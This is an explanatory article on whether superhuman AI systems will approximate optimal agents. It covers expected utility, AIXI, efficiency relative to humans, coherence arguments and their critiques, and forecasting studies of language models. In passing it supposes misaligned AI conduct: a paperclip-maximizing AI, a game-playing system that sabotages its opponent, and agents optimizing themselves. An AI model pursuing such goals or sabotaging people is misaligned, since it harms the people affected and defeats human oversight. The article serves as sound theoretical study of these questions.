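# Whether superhuman AI systems will approximate optimal agents

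## Optimal agents and the standards that fall short of optimality

An optimal agent always chooses an action with the highest expected utility available, given its evidence and unlimited computation. The concept comes from decision theory and is a reference point in arguments about superhuman AI systems, which perform better than the best humans at a task. People often predict what such a system will do by working out which action would best serve its goals. This prediction is correct by definition for an optimal agent, apart from ties, but it may fail for a superhuman system, because a program can beat every human and still fall far short of the best possible performance. How much we can assume about the program therefore depends on how close it is to optimal, or on whether some weaker standard is enough to reason from.

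### Expected utility

An agent that acts under uncertainty does not know which outcome its act will bring. Expected utility theory ranks the acts anyway. It gives each outcome a number, its utility, which measures how strongly the agent prefers that outcome, then weights each utility by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. For an act A with possible outcomes o:

EU(A) = Σ P(o if A) × U(o)

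The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking it has a utility of 5 in any weather, because the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it has a utility of 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains. The expected utility of taking the umbrella is therefore 5, and that of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so an optimal agent takes the umbrella.

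Now suppose instead that staying dry with the umbrella is worth 4, staying dry without it is worth 8, and getting wet is worth 2. The order of the outcomes has not changed, but leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so leaving it is optimal. An observer who knows only the order of an agent's preferences therefore cannot always tell which act is optimal.

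Suppose the first walker takes the umbrella and the sun shines all day. The walker carried it for nothing but made no error, because no better choice was available on the evidence. Russell and Subramanian make the general point in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that perfect rationality does not require omniscience, because the expectation is based on the agent's own beliefs. A single outcome, good or bad, is weak evidence of the quality of the choice.

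One family of arguments for taking this formula as the standard for good choices starts from waste. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an article from an online reference site on AI alignment whose main author was Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a trader called Alice who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than if she had not traded at all. Her trading is a dominated strategy, meaning that some available alternative never does worse by her own preferences and sometimes does better. The theorems in this family show, under various assumptions, that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must behave as if it were coherent, meaning that its beliefs and preferences fit one set of probabilities and one utility function.

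Coherence is a weaker property than optimality, since an agent with consistent but foolish beliefs could be coherent. But Arbital acknowledges that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute in complicated problems, because considering all the possibilities would take too much computation.

### AIXI, the ideal in full

In the umbrella problem, the probabilities are given and there are only two acts to compare. An agent in an unknown world has to supply the probabilities itself and compare long sequences of acts. The best-known attempt to define an optimal agent for that situation is AIXI, which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes as a candidate for the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

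AIXI acts in cycles. In each cycle, it takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. In tic-tac-toe, for instance, the reward could be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. AIXI's hypotheses about the world are all the computer programs that could be producing its observations. Each program has a starting weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits, so ten extra bits cut the weight by a factor of about a thousand. This weighting formalizes the rule that simpler explanations deserve more belief.

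To choose an action, AIXI discards every program that conflicts with what it has observed so far. It then goes through all possible policies, a policy being a complete plan for how to respond to whatever happens, and scores each policy p against the surviving programs q:

score(p) = Σ 2^(−length of q) × (total future reward of p in q)

The agent takes the first action of the policy with the highest score. This is the same calculation as in the umbrella example, but with every computable world instead of two kinds of weather and every possible plan instead of two acts. Exploration needs no separate rule, because an action that reduces uncertainty raises the expected reward of what comes later, and the score already includes that reward.

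*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same weighting of environments. AIXI does not collect the highest reward in every environment, and an example from Hutter shows why no agent can do so. In each of two possible worlds, the first action, 0 or 1, leads to either maximum reward forever or none forever, and the action that leads to maximum reward in one world leads to none in the other. An agent that does not know which world it is in must pick one action, so no agent does well in both.

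The weighting is also disputable, because program length depends on the programming language, or formally on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. The choice hardly matters for pure prediction, since it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can matter enormously for an agent that acts. For any computable policy, they construct a weighting that gives high probability to a world where any departure from the policy brings zero reward forever. AIXI with this "dogmatic prior" follows the policy as long as the policy's expected future reward stays above a small threshold, and so never gathers the evidence that would correct its belief. Two optimal agents with the same goals and the same evidence can therefore behave quite differently, and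 "what an optimal agent would do" has a definite meaning only for a given set of prior beliefs.

No computer can run AIXI. Some of the programs it must consider never finish, and, as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) notes, no procedure can determine in general whether a given program will halt. Leike and Hutter (2015) found in *On the Computability of AIXI* that the exact agent is not even "limit computable", meaning that no ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that is sure to settle on AIXI's choice. Ties between actions are part of the problem. When two actions have equal value, AIXI can take either, but establishing that the values are equal rather than very close can take forever. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem, and Leike and Hutter show that a version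 of AIXI with such a margin is limit computable. One can stop its calculation at any time and get a provisional answer, but without knowing how good that answer is.

So approximation is possible in principle, but it can require an enormous amount of computation. Hutter's computable version considers only programs of up to l bits and lets each run for time t, and its computation time grows as t × 2^l. With a limit of 300 bits, about 37 characters of plain text, 2^l is already roughly 2 × 10^90. Genewein and colleagues conclude that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing resources for linear gains in intelligence, though less crude versions exist and researchers are still improving them. They also point to a gap in the ideal itself. AIXI is not computable but all its hypotheses are, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI.

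### Standards below the ideal

If no physical system can be optimal in general, a claim that some AI is "as good as optimal" has to mean something weaker. The table lists five standards, from most to least demanding.

| Standard | What the system must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal in general | Take the action with the highest expected utility in every situation, with no limit on computation | AIXI, on paper only |
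| Perfect in one solved domain | Choose, in every position of a game, a move that keeps the best result obtainable against any opponent | Tic-tac-toe programs |
| Best program for a given machine | Run the program that does best on average among all those the machine can run | Simple machines with simple tasks |
| Efficient relative to humans | Make no error that humans can systematically predict in advance or improve on | A strong chess program, relative to an ordinary player |
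| Merely superhuman | Perform better than the best humans, whatever errors remain | Chess programs since the 2000s |

The standards at the top of the table are impractical because of the computation time they require. With unlimited computation, chess is trivial, since a program can follow every line of play to the end of the game. Russell and Subramanian remark that a program which reasons its way to the right move may take 10^50 times too long. Their alternative, bounded optimality (the third row), applies to programs instead of single moves. A finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so one of them is the best, or a few are tied for best.

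A system can meet the standard in one row without meeting all the lower ones, though people often assume otherwise. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a person can learn perfect play in a short time, so a perfect program draws against every competent human and is not superhuman. Arbital's *Superintelligent* accounts for such cases by defining a superintelligence as a system that is far above all humans or "at least 'optimal'" in every cognitive domain. The article adds that what counts as optimal depends on where the domain ends. Perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, but a system playing in the real world with a strong enough goal of winning could sabotage the other player, and the perfect move within the rules would no longer be the best action available.

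Chess programs are superhuman by a wide margin but not optimal. As Russell (2017) put it in *Defining Intelligence*, "We can't even maximize utility on a chessboard". Whether the programs are efficient relative to humans is harder to settle, and Arbital's articles differ. *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* places them at about that level in 2016, because teams of a human and a computer were starting to lose to computers alone, though it asks readers for a citation. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* denies that every move that looks like a mistake must be secretly clever, and calls the programs efficient only relative to an ordinary player. Both articles may be right, since match results can show that human advice no longer helps on average without showing the much stronger claim that no human can ever find a better move in a single position.

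The last two rows differ in principle because a superhuman system can still have strange weak spots. Arbital describes a program whose play shocks human masters but which sometimes makes moves those masters can see are wrong, so it is superhuman but not efficient. A system can also meet the standard in the third row without meeting those below it, since the best possible chess program for a pocket calculator could still lose to a club player.

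Each row also supports a different inference. If a system is superhuman at a game, one can predict that it will win, but not that it will find any particular move. If a system is efficient and a person can name a plan that serves its goals better than plan X, the system will not choose X unless the person has misjudged one of the plans. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls efficiency sufficient but not necessary for a system to see what humans see, and a system that is good but not efficient may well find the same plan. Optimality would support the strongest inference, that no plan, known to humans or not, is better than the one the system chose. The action itself would often remain unpredictable, because working out the best action takes more computation than anyone has.

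### Two distances

Much of the confusion in this area comes from conflating how far an AI system outperforms the best people with how far it falls short of an optimal agent that has the same evidence. A match against humans shows how the system compares with people, but it doesn't measure how far the system is from optimal.

A program's lead over humans and its distance from optimal performance can occur in any combination. In tic-tac-toe, both are zero. In checkers, where Arbital counts computer play as perfect from 2007, the program is ahead of humans and cannot improve further. In chess, it is far ahead of humans and can still improve by an unknown amount. A program can also have no lead over humans and be far from optimal when good solutions exist but cannot be found in practice. Arbital compares this to looking for a single peak in a perfectly flat plain, where nothing indicates which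 way to walk. Another example is a cipher that can be broken only by trying every key. A human and a superhuman computer would both fail to find the key, but an agent with unlimited computation would find it if the coded message determines it.

The words "with the same evidence" matter because even an optimal agent can fail for lack of evidence. In another of Hutter's examples, one output out of N earns a reward and nothing indicates which, so any agent may need N − 1 failed attempts before it succeeds. Those failures don't show that the agent is less than optimal.

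If we knew the total distance from humans to the optimum on a common scale, we could calculate either of the two distances from the other. Nobody knows that total outside solved domains, and experts have guessed it badly. Go players measure differences in strength by handicap stones, which the weaker player places on the board before play begins. According to a remark quoted on Arbital, masters of the game had believed they were one or two stones below perfect play, and revised this to three or four after facing Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo. Losing to AlphaGo did not show them how far the program itself was below perfect play.

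Genewein and colleagues place humans, superintelligence and AIXI on one continuum, scored by average reward over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. To count as superintelligent, a system must reliably outperform, across virtually all domains, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem. By their account, even that system falls short of AIXI, the endpoint of the scale. They also warn that the abilities of actual systems may be jagged, far above humans in one task and below them in the next, so an average can hide large differences between tasks. Distances on the scale are therefore best measured one domain at a time.

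Neither distance shows whether people could notice the errors that remain in a superhuman system, and opinions on this differ. One view, which Arbital states in terms of coherence, is that strong optimization removes the errors people can see, so a powerful system will look optimal to humans even where it is not. Another, which draws on Russell's account of finite machines, is that capable systems keep their heuristics, rules that take little computation and usually give a good answer but sometimes a wrong one, because no finite machine can do without them. A third is that humans already perform close to the best possible level in many tasks, which leaves little room for improvement.

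## Efficiency relative to humans

Whether people can notice a superhuman system's errors depends on both the people and the system. Eliezer Yudkowsky's definition of efficiency on Arbital allows for this because it is relative to a particular person or group within a particular domain.

An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict the direction in which its estimates are wrong. It is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy achieves at least as much expected utility, by its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of in the same domain. If an agent has both properties in every domain, relative to all of humanity, Yudkowsky calls it simply "efficient" and considers it almost surely superintelligent.

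His example for beliefs is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. No superintelligence could know the exact figure, but a person would have no grounds for betting that its estimate is too low rather than too high. Suppose someone predicts that it will guess 10% too low, because hydrogen atoms are light and it might overlook that. The superintelligence also knows how light they are, and it can carry out for itself any reasoning that leads a person to add 10%.

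An efficient agent must be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that a human or a human institution uses. If people could consider hypotheses that the agent could not represent, and such hypotheses were sometimes true, people would sometimes predict better than the agent. For the same reason, an instrumentally efficient agent must search at least as wide a range of strategies as humans can.

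### What the market comparison supports

In ordinary experience, the price of a heavily traded share comes closest to epistemic efficiency. According to the efficient-market hypothesis, the price already reflects what the public knows, so nobody can use public information to predict reliably which way it will move. Arbital applies the hypothesis only to short periods, saying that anyone who believes they can repeatedly predict 10% moves in the share prices of large American companies a month ahead is mistaken.

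An efficient price can still turn out to be badly wrong. A drug company's shares might trade at $100 just before a trial result, with a 20% chance of rising by $20 and an 80% chance of falling by $5. The expected change is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 5 = 0, so nobody can expect to profit by buying or selling beforehand, even though the price is certain to move and $100 will look like a mistake afterwards.

Trading keeps the price there. Someone who knows the share is worth $110 buys it, which pushes the price up until the opportunity is gone. Someone who knows it is worth $90 can borrow shares and sell them, which pushes the price down. Nobody can borrow and sell a particular house, so house prices can stay predictably too high for a long time.

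Markets therefore provide at least one real case of estimates that are often wrong but that most people cannot improve. Yudkowsky would be as skeptical of someone who claims to outdo an efficient agent's estimates as a believer in efficient markets is of an uncle who boasts that he foresaw a rise in General Motors shares. But the comparison doesn't show that an AI system will ever reach this level of efficiency, because thousands of outsiders with money at stake remove a market's errors, while an AI system's errors have to be found by the system itself or its developers.

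*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats a reasoner's probabilities for mathematical statements as share prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a probability of 50% means that the reasoner will buy or sell a share at 50 cents. Traders are programs that run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days that have passed. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no such trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. For example, if no fast method exists for guessing distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" should settle near 10 cents, because a trader could profit from any other lasting price.

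Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists, so something close to epistemic efficiency is possible relative to a whole class of programs. But the guarantee is weak in practice. It holds only in the limit, with poor bounds on how long the reasoner takes to converge, and the known algorithm uses computing resources inefficiently.

### How large the remaining errors can be

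Efficiency limits only the errors you can predict, so the others can be of any size. Suppose an agent estimates the costs of many building projects. Its estimates are on average 10 units too high, and its errors scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 30. Its mean squared error is then

bias² + variance = 10² + 30² = 1000

If you know that the agent's estimates run 10 too high, you can subtract 10 from each and cut the mean squared error from 1,000 to 900. If you can't know this, you can't improve the estimates, and the agent is efficient relative to you. A better model of building costs, using the same evidence, might reduce the mean squared error to 25. The typical error would then be 5 instead of about 32, so an agent that you can't correct may still make errors more than six times as large as necessary.

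Estimates can also be inefficient when their average bias is zero. Suppose they average 20 too high for bridges and 20 too low for tunnels, with equal numbers of each, and the errors have a total variance of 900. These biases cancel, but anyone who knows the pattern can correct both groups and remove 20² = 400 of the variance. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a forecasting system built on a language model. The system tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics.

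A practical test of an agent's efficiency is to mix its estimates with someone else's and check whether the mixture is more accurate than the agent alone. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports this test for the paper's own language-model forecaster and prediction-market prices. It measures accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. On 1,610 questions about politics, economics and technology, the market scored 0.111 and the forecaster 0.126, but a mixture of about two-thirds market and one-third forecaster scored 0.106. The market was therefore not efficient relative to the forecaster, even though it was more accurate. On an easier set of 76 questions, the forecaster scored 0.075, the market 0.097 and the mixture 0.079. Mixing in the market price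 did not improve on the forecaster there, as one would expect if the forecaster were efficient relative to the market, though 76 questions are too few to settle the matter.

### Chess programs and corporations

Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* illustrates instrumental efficiency by comparing a chess program from 1985 with one from 2015. A fairly strong amateur could sometimes beat the older program and might notice quirks in its play, such as moving its queen more often than it needed to win. Without a computer's help, the same amateur can find no such quirks in the newer program, and can explain each of its moves only by saying that it had a good chance of leading to a win. If a move looks odd, the amateur should suspect that it is better than it looks, or that the move they expected is worse than it looks.

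The metaphor in the title is a mindless time machine that checks how many paperclips each possible output would lead to and always produces the output that leads to the most. Yudkowsky uses it to discourage people from imagining that they could talk a paperclip-making AI into a friendlier plan. Arbital warns against using it to judge what such an AI could do, since a time machine could produce the answer to a 4096-bit encryption key at once. The time machine is more powerful than even an optimal agent, because it has access to the actual outcomes, while an optimal agent has to weigh the evidence for them. An efficient agent may be much weaker than either, as long as people cannot tell where it falls short.

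Efficient-market theory gives no reason to expect strategies to be efficient in the way prices are. A price is a single number that a trader who knows better can move in the right direction by trading, but a strategy is chosen from an enormous range of plans, and somebody has to think of the plan first. Arbital gives the example of a nuclear plant that runs on liquid thorium fuel. Nobody knows how to spend $100 million to create a well-traded market that would design the plant so well that any engineer who thought they had a better design would be wrong. Some markets can compare plans that people have already proposed, by pricing what a company's shares would be worth if it adopted each plan, but most corporations don't use them.

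This is also why Yudkowsky denies that corporations are efficient, even when their share prices are. A company's share price often jumps when the company dismisses a bad chief executive. Investors may have known for years that the executive was a bad choice, and the price may have reflected this, but they could not make money by correcting the mistake, so the executive stayed. If corporations were instrumentally efficient, a customer could get the best reactor design that humans can imagine just by writing a suitable contract.

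Corporations can still be superhuman at some things. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* points out that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers, because the work divides well among many people. Playing Go doesn't divide this way, so a company the size of Microsoft that took up the game in 2010 would probably have played little better than its strongest player and lost to the world champion. The article says that corporate strategy resembles Go more than aircraft design, and that corporations often plan less well than their smartest employee. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* accepts the label only in a limited sense, placing corporations closest to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "collective superintelligence", a term he reserves for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any present human group.

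### The inference rule

People can rule out that an efficient agent will follow a given plan if they can name a better one. Arbital applies this rule to an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Suppose someone claims, for example, that the AI would trade with humans because they are productive. If you can think of a strategy that would yield more paperclips, you shouldn't expect the AI to trade, but you shouldn't confidently expect it to follow your strategy either, because there may be an even better one that nobody has thought of.

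If the AI does use X, then either Y had a flaw that you missed or X is worth more than you thought. Yudkowsky would normally leave out these possibilities and reply that the AI wouldn't use X because Y would produce more paperclips. He thinks that raising them every time gives them more weight than they deserve.

The weight given to a person's objection to an agent's choice should depend on how reliable the person is compared with the agent. Suppose a chess program picks the worse of two moves once in a thousand times, and an amateur does so once in ten. If they disagree and their errors are independent, the odds that the amateur is wrong are 0.1 × 0.999 to 0.9 × 0.001, or about 111 to 1. For an analyst who errs only once in a thousand times, the odds are even, so the program is not efficient relative to that analyst.

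The rule also requires that Y is available to the agent and that you have identified its goal correctly. In the paperclip story the goal is part of the premise, and in chess the rules supply it. With an actual AI system, a choice that looks poor may mean that the system is pursuing a different goal. The conclusion is also only as strong as the assumption that the agent is efficient. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that most arguments about AI risk don't need an assumption this strong.

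### Whether self-correction guarantees efficiency

A commenter on the Arbital page offers a short proof that every superintelligence would be efficient at all tasks. The proof assumes that an AI would correct any bias it knew about, and that a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions. If humans could predict one of those errors, the superintelligence could predict it too and would already have corrected it, so no such error can exist.

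Arbital defines a superintelligence as far above all humans, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain, which presumably includes predicting one's own errors. This definition does not guarantee the proof's assumption about prediction, because a system can be much better than humans at a task overall and still miss a case that a human gets right. Suppose a system is prone to 100 kinds of error and can predict 95 of them, while humans can predict only 60. If even one of the 60 is among the 5 that the system misses, it is not efficient. The proof works only if the system can predict every error that any human can predict. That condition is epistemic efficiency applied to the task of predicting errors, so on this reading the proof assumes its conclusion.

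The conclusion follows if each kind of error counts as its own domain, since a superintelligence must then by definition be at least as good as humans at predicting every kind. But this definition excludes blind spots that humans can see, so nobody could call a system superintelligent before checking that it had none. People have found such blind spots in Go programs that beat every human champion. Arbital itself makes a weaker claim than the proof, that superintelligence should "almost always" imply epistemic efficiency.

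The proof also ignores differences in evidence. If you have three coins in your pocket and the AI has no way to find out how many there are, you can tell whether its guess is too high or too low, however well it reasons. The example of estimating the hydrogen in a star doesn't raise this problem because nobody has private information about the answer. Efficiency relative to all of humanity is plausible only if the agent has access to the evidence that humans have.

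The assumption about correction holds in simple cases: an agent that knows its estimates run 10 too high can subtract 10. Language models have not always managed similar corrections. Alur and colleagues found that the models behind their forecaster hedged toward 50%, for example giving 60% where about 85% was right. Rewording the instructions mostly failed to stop this, but applying a fixed formula to the final forecasts did help. The formula multiplies the logarithm of the odds by √3, which turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%. On 498 questions, it improved the Brier score of forecasts averaged over ten runs from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The researchers took the √3 from earlier work rather than fitting it to these questions, so they predicted the direction of the errors in advance. The complete system was about as accurate as "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, but without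 the formula its forecasts were not efficient relative to the people who ran it.

Alur and colleagues suspect that the hedging comes from training on human feedback. If so, the number a model gives may not be its best estimate, and the model may have no incentive to correct it. The proof, however, assumes an agent that aims to be accurate.

Later models seem to have lost this bias. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied the same type of correction to a forecaster based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and its Brier score became 1.68% worse. But averaging ten runs improved the score by 6.57%. Anyone who can rerun the forecaster can therefore predict the direction of some of its errors. For example, if one run gives 80% and nine others average 60%, the 80% is probably too high.

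The forecasts also contradicted one another. Yuan and colleagues trained a small language model to reconcile forecasts of related events, and it cut the score by 9.32%. A system can reduce some contradictions without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose it gives an event a probability of 70% and its opposite 40%, which add up to 110%. Changing these to 65% and 35% lowers their total squared error from 0.25 to 0.245 if the event happens, and from 0.85 to 0.845 if it doesn't.

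An agent can also understand some errors completely and still be unable to correct them. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend who can read your exact beliefs with a brain scanner and asks how likely it is that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If your probability at that time is below 80%, the claim is true and your figure was too low; otherwise, the claim is false and your figure was too high. A logical inductor's answers to a series of such questions approach 80%, but anyone who can see the exact figure knows whether the claim is true. The case is artificial, though a published forecast that changes what people do can create a similar problem.

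Even if the proof succeeded for estimates, it would not establish instrumental efficiency. A chess program may correctly estimate that one in fifty of its moves is a mistake without being able to identify those moves or find better ones. An agent may also estimate the value of every strategy it considers without bias and still never consider a better one that a human would have suggested.

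## The view that strong optimization removes the errors we can see

Defining efficiency doesn't show that any system will be efficient. But Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect that powerful systems will stop making one kind of visible error, violations of coherence. In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, he argues that incoherence leaves an agent worse off, that many processes work to remove visible losses, and that any incoherence simple enough for people to predict is easy enough for the agent to remove.

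### What incoherence costs

Suppose you prefer San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and you will pay $50 for a taxi to wherever you would rather be. If you start in Berkeley, three rides bring you back there with $150 less. Each ride looks reasonable, but staying at home would have left you in the same place with more money, so the round trip is a dominated strategy. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump. Yudkowsky credits the original version of the example to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. The example works only because you also consistently prefer more money to less.

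The Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais, shows a less obvious kind of incoherence. Offered either $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million, most people take the certain million. Offered either a 10% chance of $1 million or a 9% chance of $5 million, most people take the 9% chance. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, these choices require that

U($1 million) > 0.9 × U($5 million)

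0.09 × U($5 million) > 0.1 × U($1 million)

Multiplying the lower line by 10 gives 0.9 × U($5 million) > U($1 million), which contradicts the upper line. Anyone who would make both choices therefore has no consistent utility function.

Yudkowsky turns this into a loss of one or two cents. Two ten-sided dice give a number from 00 to 99, and a switch determines the prize. In position A, the numbers 90 to 99 pay $1 million. In position B, the numbers 91 to 99 pay $5 million. The switch starts at A, and a person with the usual preferences pays a cent to move it to B. The first die, which gives the tens digit, then comes up 9. Position A now pays $1 million for certain and position B has a 90% chance of paying $5 million, so the person pays another cent to move the switch back. If the first die shows any other digit, there is no prize and the person has lost one cent. Whatever the dice showed,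 the person would have won the same prize without the loss by leaving the switch at A.

A person who foresees the second payment can avoid the loss by refusing to make the first. This changes the person's plan but not their preferences, so an agent can stop losing money without becoming coherent. Several of the objections to Yudkowsky's argument depend on this possibility.

### Pressure against visible waste

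An agent that has lost $150 on taxis may notice and change its habits. Its programmers may also notice, since they don't want their AI to spend money on circular journeys. Training can remove the behavior even if nobody notices. Reinforcement learning adjusts a program so that it earns more of a numerical reward, and if that reward depends on money, a policy that wastes money will earn less of it. All of these corrections can happen without anyone recognizing the behavior as irrational, as long as it produces clear losses in particular cases.

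Yudkowsky points out that a process might be strong enough to produce an advanced agent and still overlook a particular form of incoherence. For instance, if a training environment never offers the same trade twice, circular preferences may never reduce the agent's reward. The incoherence would survive only if the agent also tolerated it, because otherwise the agent would remove it later.

### Why predictable incoherence should be cheap to remove

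Perfect coherence takes more computation than any real agent has, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls a serious drawback of the classical picture. In Yudkowsky's example, A is a theorem and B is a lemma that makes A much easier to prove. An agent might give A a probability of 60%, and then, when someone asks about A and B together, see how useful B is and answer 70%. But the probability that both are true can't be higher than the probability that A is true. The agent never held both figures at once, but an observer could point out the contradiction.

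He therefore defends the weaker claim that humans will not be able to predict any specific, large violation. If a person can predict a violation, the agent has enough computing power to predict it too, and if the violation is large enough for people to care about, it does enough damage to be worth fixing.

This view is quite plausible for preferences. An agent that chooses among 1,000 options could store a separate preference for each of the 499,500 pairs, and then a cycle could appear in any of about 166 million groups of three. If it instead gives each option a single score and always picks the option with the higher score, it can't have a cycle and needs only 1,000 numbers, so coherence takes less storage than incoherence. Beliefs are harder to make coherent, because a mathematical statement has endless consequences and no short list of scores makes them all consistent.

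The argument also has the same gap as the proof that every superintelligence is efficient, since an agent with far more computing power than its critics may still not use it where it is needed.

If the argument succeeds, the agent will look coherent to us, but it need not be optimal or even efficient, since it could still consistently overestimate the cost of bridges. To show that it is efficient, the argument must also show that the same pressures remove factual errors that people can see. Training can remove such errors where it compares the agent's estimates with the true costs, but many questions have no known answer.

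### The exceptions Yudkowsky allows

Some incoherence may do no damage, in which case removing it would not be worth even a tiny amount of computation. People might be able to predict such incoherence, but nobody could use it to make the agent worse off. Yudkowsky also accepts that some unusual designs probably escape the argument, and that something better than probability theory and decision theory may exist, since humans have not been looking for very long. He concludes that a safe method of developing AI should not depend on the system becoming coherent.

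The argument also assumes that strong and general optimization has shaped the agent. In *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, Yudkowsky and Bagiński give two reasons to expect this of any agent powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival. The practical ways of building such an agent involve a lot of optimization, and once built, the agent would probably optimize itself. The exception is a system that gets its power from running known algorithms on a great deal of computing power, and that somehow cannot modify itself or build other agents. They consider self-optimization harder to prevent than optimization during construction.

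The version of the article last edited in November 2025 gives no probability for this claim. According to a reader who quoted the original page in a forum discussion, Yudkowsky had put it at 75%. That estimate implies a 25% chance that a premise of the coherence argument is false, although an agent that had not been strongly optimized could still be coherent.

It is not obvious what the 75% refers to. Another participant in the discussion would have given more than 95%, because nobody will stumble on a powerful agent at random, but also thought that an agent made by applying a lot of computing power to a known algorithm would not be an exception. Known algorithms are often highly optimized already, as Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the shortest path through a network is. A trained neural network probably counts as highly optimized too. A developer makes one by applying a lot of computing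 power to a known training method, and that computing power goes into optimizing the network.

### Whether any behavior can count as incoherent

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that coherence rules out no behavior at all. For any agent, however strange, one can define a utility function over complete histories of the world:

U(history, action) = 1 if the agent would in fact take that action after that history, and 0 otherwise

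The agent maximizes this function perfectly. A robot that twitches at random can be described as wanting exactly those twitches, and the taxi passenger as someone who enjoys going round in circles. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that coherence doesn't logically require an agent to be "goal-directed", which roughly means acting as if it were working toward some result in the world.

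Defenders of the argument reply that training would not produce such an agent. An environment that rewards results penalizes strategies that run in circles, and there is no reason to expect it to instill a desire for one particular series of twitches. One proposed repair formalizes this by treating two histories as the same outcome if no process that shapes agents would ever distinguish between them. No such process selects for an exact sequence of random twitches, so all such sequences count as one outcome, and no utility function over these outcomes can favor the sequence the robot produced.

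The reply works, but the conclusion that an intelligent system will pursue goals in the world now depends on facts about how people build and train AI systems, not on the mathematics alone. Shah accepts arguments of that kind and thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems, but he objects to presenting the conclusion as a consequence of the theorems.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, extended the objection in 2019. The standard theorems describe hypothetical choices at a single moment, while Yudkowsky's examples describe behavior over time, so the definition of coherence has to change. If an agent's preferences concern only the state of the world at each moment, the taxi loop is incoherent, but so are some ordinary goals. An author might want at least one person to read a book every year for a thousand years, and no one could tell from a single moment whether that has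 happened. If preferences can concern whole histories, Shah's construction applies and any behavior is coherent. Ngo concluded that researchers can't use formal coherence to predict how real agents behave and should study goal-directedness directly, even though the concept is vague.

People can recognize a wasted $150 without a formal definition, and they would be surprised to see a superintelligence waste money this way. But they are assuming that the passenger wants to be in a certain city and to keep the money. The same trip may be worth $150 to a tourist who wants to see all three cities. Predicting that an AI system won't waste resources therefore requires some knowledge of what the system values.

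### Preferences with gaps

The best-known theorem behind the coherence argument is due to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It says that an agent can be modeled as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences among gambles satisfy four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
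- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. The taxi passenger violates this.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. The usual choices in the Allais paradox violate this.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when the risk of Z is small enough, but not when the risk is large enough.

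The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that this theorem contains nothing about dominated strategies. In *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023), he reviews the results people usually cite and finds none showing that every agent that fails to maximize expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in some situation. Dutch book arguments, which show how to construct bets that guarantee a loss, restrict only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem does involve dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

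Thornley doubts the completeness condition. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent between them, you would take the egg plus a dollar over the album. If you still can't choose when the dollar is added, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

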